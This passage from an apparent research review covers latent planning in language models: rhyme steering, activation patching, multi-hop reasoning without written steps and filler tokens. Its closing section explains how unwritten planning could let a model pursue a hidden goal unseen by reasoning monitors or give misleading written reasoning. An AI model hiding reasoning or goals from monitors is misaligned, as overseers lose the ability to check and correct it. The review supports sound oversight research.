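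They also examined Gemma 2, a pretrained model with two billion parameters. They removed many features, one at a time, and compared each removal's effect on later predictions with its effect on the next one. The features that mattered mostly for later predictions contributed less than others to a linear predictor of the next few tokens. The researchers consider this strong evidence that ordinary look-ahead in text comes from breadcrumbs. However, the evidence concerns words up to about five tokens ahead in general text, where much of what follows is guessable. Writing a poem with a fixed rhyme might need something other than breadcrumbs.

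Leela's training does not reward preparing for later outputs, because each position is a separate example. The network represents a rook move at ply 3 because this helps it judge the current position. A language model, however, could store a later word for future use without letting it affect the next word. Finding that a language model represents a later word is therefore weaker evidence of look-ahead than finding that Leela represents the rook move.

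### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Researchers now distinguish two parts of planning in text. In forward planning, an early representation causes a particular word to appear later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to that word. Backward planning is closer to look-ahead in chess, because the future choice affects the present one.

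The best-known example comes from Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), who studied rhyming couplets written by Claude 3.5 Haiku. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey's team found features that represented "rabbit" before the model began the second line. When they suppressed these features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. When they added a feature for "green", the line could end in "green", even though it doesn't rhyme.

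Changing "rabbit" to "habit" also changed the words before it, from "like a starving" to "a powerful". This is about as direct as evidence for backward planning can be, but it came from a few examples in one closed model, and outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment.

Maar and colleagues therefore tried a simpler method on 23 open models with between one and 32 billion parameters. They wrote first lines for ten families of rhymes, such as words ending in "-ing" or "-ight". For a pair of families, they steered the model with

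steering vector = 1.5 × (average activations for the new rhyme − average activations for the original rhyme)

and added the vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. With Gemma 2 9B, a second line that had read "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Except in the weakest rhymers, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed at all.

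Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words lead up to the rhyme by removing the first line and the final word and having each model finish what was left. All the models supplied a word from the intended rhyme family more often than chance. They conclude that implicit planning is universal, even in models with one billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reach a more cautious conclusion about the Qwen-3 models. They first tested a case that requires planning only one word past the next. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the model must write "an" if it is going to say "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was right.

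That model had features for "accountant" before it wrote the article. Removing such features made "an" less likely. In models that had failed, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", perhaps because "a" is the default and needs no planning.

The results for couplets were mixed. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 percent. The steering also changed the rest of the second line. But when Hanna and Ameisen removed the final word and kept steering toward the new rhyme, the models produced it no more often after the changed line than after the original.

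The two papers measure the lead-up to the rhyme differently, so they don't flatly contradict each other. Maar and colleagues remove the first line and compare the result with chance. An effect can pass that test and still be too small to appear when steering already pushes the model toward the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen did find a few features for specific words, such as "night" before "in the night", that shaped a short phrase. This suggests that the models plan over a few words more than over a whole line.

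*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examines where the information about a rhyme is when a model uses it. Probes could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at a single token with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at layer 33 produced the other rhyme 63 percent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer.

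Those two models kept relying on the last word of the first line. Changing the activations on that word is a little like changing the word itself, so steering there would also affect a model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the second line, by looking back at the first. Interventions at the line break are stronger evidence that the model has already prepared something for the next line.

In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Replacing everything at the line break achieved 63 percent, and patching only the path through these heads achieved 57 percent, or 90 percent of that effect. No single head had a measurable effect, unlike L12H12 in T82. The test used just five pairs of couplets with 20 samples each, and the 63 percent has a margin of about 15 points either way, so the exact figure is much less certain than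 the contrast between the models.

Size alone doesn't explain the contrast, since the Llama model has 70 billion parameters. Jenner and colleagues were right not to rely on their probe alone, because in two of these three models a probe detects a rhyme at a place where the model barely uses it.

### What models solve without written steps

Rhyming involves only one constraint, but harder tests require several steps and an immediate answer. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt used questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model must recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon, without writing down 86. Greenblatt calls this a two-hop question because it chains two facts.

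Such tests can mislead because a model may have seen the combination in training or may guess a common answer. Greenblatt combined unrelated facts and chose question types for which the most common answer would be right less than 5 percent of the time. The questions also avoid phrases like "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson.

In some runs, the prompt included "filler" after the question, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. Filler contains no information about the answer but gives the model more tokens to process before it replies.

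| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (best setting) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

Newer models generally did better, though Claude Opus 4 beat the newer Opus 4.5. No model did much better than chance with four hops. The Gemini scores are less certain because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off. Greenblatt wrote the start of its reply and marked any response that came with reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that the service sometimes hid the model's reasoning.

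Whether the steps must happen in sequence matters more than how many there are. When Greenblatt asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7 percent of the time. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, its accuracy was only 7.3 percent. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89.0 to 36.0 percent. A model can recall two separate facts in parallel, in the same layers, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum.

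Chaining is much easier when the facts are in the prompt. When the prompt repeated the problem and included tables of all the possible answers to each step, Opus 4.5 chained three steps perfectly and four steps more than 75 percent of the time, so the number of layers doesn't rule out four steps. Recalling facts from training probably takes more layers than matching text in a table, or happens too late for the next step to use the result.

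Whether a model can combine facts also depends on how it learned them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) taught invented facts to models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, so the models could not have memorized the combinations. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with one they had already learned. A model can therefore learn both facts needed for an answer and still be unable to combine them without written reasoning. Critics of the look-ahead account expect a similar failure in chess when a combination is missing from the training data, even if the network has learned all its parts.

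Greenblatt also tested mathematics, with 907 fairly easy competition problems. Well-known competitions were unusable because Opus 4.5 immediately got 80 to 90 percent of their problems right, regardless of difficulty, which suggests it had memorized the answers. On the new set, it solved 45 percent without written reasoning and about 91 percent with it. Without written reasoning, it solved about half of the problems that would take a strong high-school competitor three or four minutes.

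Adding filler tokens raised accuracy from 45 to 51 percent, and so did repeating the problem five times. One reader objected that filler might help only by signaling that a correct answer is expected. Greenblatt tried describing the filler differently, and the wording made almost no difference as long as the tokens were there. Rows of dots and meaningless Latin worked about as well as numbers.

All these scores are for models available by the end of 2025, so they don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do without written reasoning.

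### What written steps add

Filler and written reasoning both give a model more forward passes, but only written reasoning can feed a result back into the first layer. Suppose a model has 60 layers and needs 40 of them to retrieve Tesla's age at death, 86. Looking up element 86 would take another 40, so the model can't do both in one pass. If it writes "86", the next pass takes that number as input and can use all 60 layers for the lookup.

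In general, a model with L layers that writes T tokens before its answer can perform up to

L × (T + 1)

layers of computation in sequence. With 60 layers and 100 written tokens, that is 6,060 instead of 60.

Filler tokens don't increase the number of steps a model can do in sequence. The prompt fixes their content in advance, and attention passes information only from lower layers to higher ones, so the longest sequence still has 60 steps. But the model can do additional work in parallel at each filler token and store the results for the answer. This fits the gains on sums and on short chains of facts, where a model may benefit from several attempts at recalling the same fact.

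Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns the idea into a measure that researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed. A system's opaque serial depth is the length of its longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything people can read. If written tokens count as readable, the model in the example has an opaque depth of about 60 layers, no matter how much it writes.

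MAV's written search uses the same principle. Each position and value the model writes becomes input for the next step, so the search can go deeper than a single pass allows.

### How far the chess results carry over

One argument against planning in language models is that a system that spends constant time on each token can't be reasoning in any principled way. Maar and colleagues quote a version of this argument from Kambhampati and colleagues (2024). T82 weakens it, because T82 also spends constant computation on each chess position and still looks ahead in some of them.

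These results make unwritten look-ahead in language models more plausible, but they don't show how common or how deep it is. Jenner and colleagues could look for a future move on its target square, but text has no equivalent set of locations to check. Ma and Rui found that even for a rhyme, the tokens at which it is in active use can differ between models.

Each chess puzzle also had a single known winning line. A paragraph can continue in many acceptable ways, and no engine can identify which one a model should be planning. Rhymes and chains of facts are popular test cases because, unlike most text, they have only one or a few right answers. Success on them may not predict what a model does when writing an essay or negotiating.

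Leela was trained to predict the results of a search, whereas most of a language model's early training is predicting text that people wrote. Hanna and Ameisen note that this kind of training may even reduce the pressure to plan. If the model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", so the model doesn't have to continue from its mistake. They expect more pressure when a model learns by reinforcement from text it wrote itself, as current reasoning models do. Comparing the same model before and after such training would test this.

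A language model keeps its activations from earlier tokens, so a plan it forms at a line break can influence the whole next line. Leela's T82 network lacks this advantage because it starts from scratch at every turn. The Sokoban network also carries its plan forward, and passes it through the same layers again. A transformer's stored activations can feed only higher layers, so the model has to write something down to refine a plan indefinitely.

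The T82 results also don't show that a language model can plan about three to seven steps ahead. Looking three plies ahead in chess, chaining three facts and planning a rhyme eight words away are different kinds of problem, and nobody has shown that they take similar numbers of layers.

### Monitoring models by reading their reasoning

Many safety measures depend on people or programs reading what a model writes before it acts. Hanna and Ameisen worry that a model that is good at planning unwritten steps could pursue a hidden goal without alerting these monitors, though they found little complex planning in the Qwen-3 models they studied. Tasks that need many steps in sequence are easier to monitor, because a standard language model has to write out its intermediate results.

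This protection doesn't extend to short calculations, because a model that can combine three facts in one pass can also reach a short conclusion and leave it out of its written reasoning. The chess model trained on single moves shows that written reasoning can also be misleading. Its misleading reasoning arose from ordinary rewards for good answers, without any incentive to deceive.

Reading activations could help monitor such models, but a network may not carry out a plan it represents internally. T82 sometimes finds a winning move and then overrides it, and two of the models Ma and Rui tested made almost no use of the rhyme at the line break. Monitoring would require knowing which representations affect the output, and researchers have established this for language models only in small cases.

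Changes in design could also allow longer chains of reasoning that nobody can read. A model that passed its activations directly back to its first layer, without turning them into words, could reason this way for any number of steps. Redwood Research proposes that AI companies disclose how far their architectures allow this.
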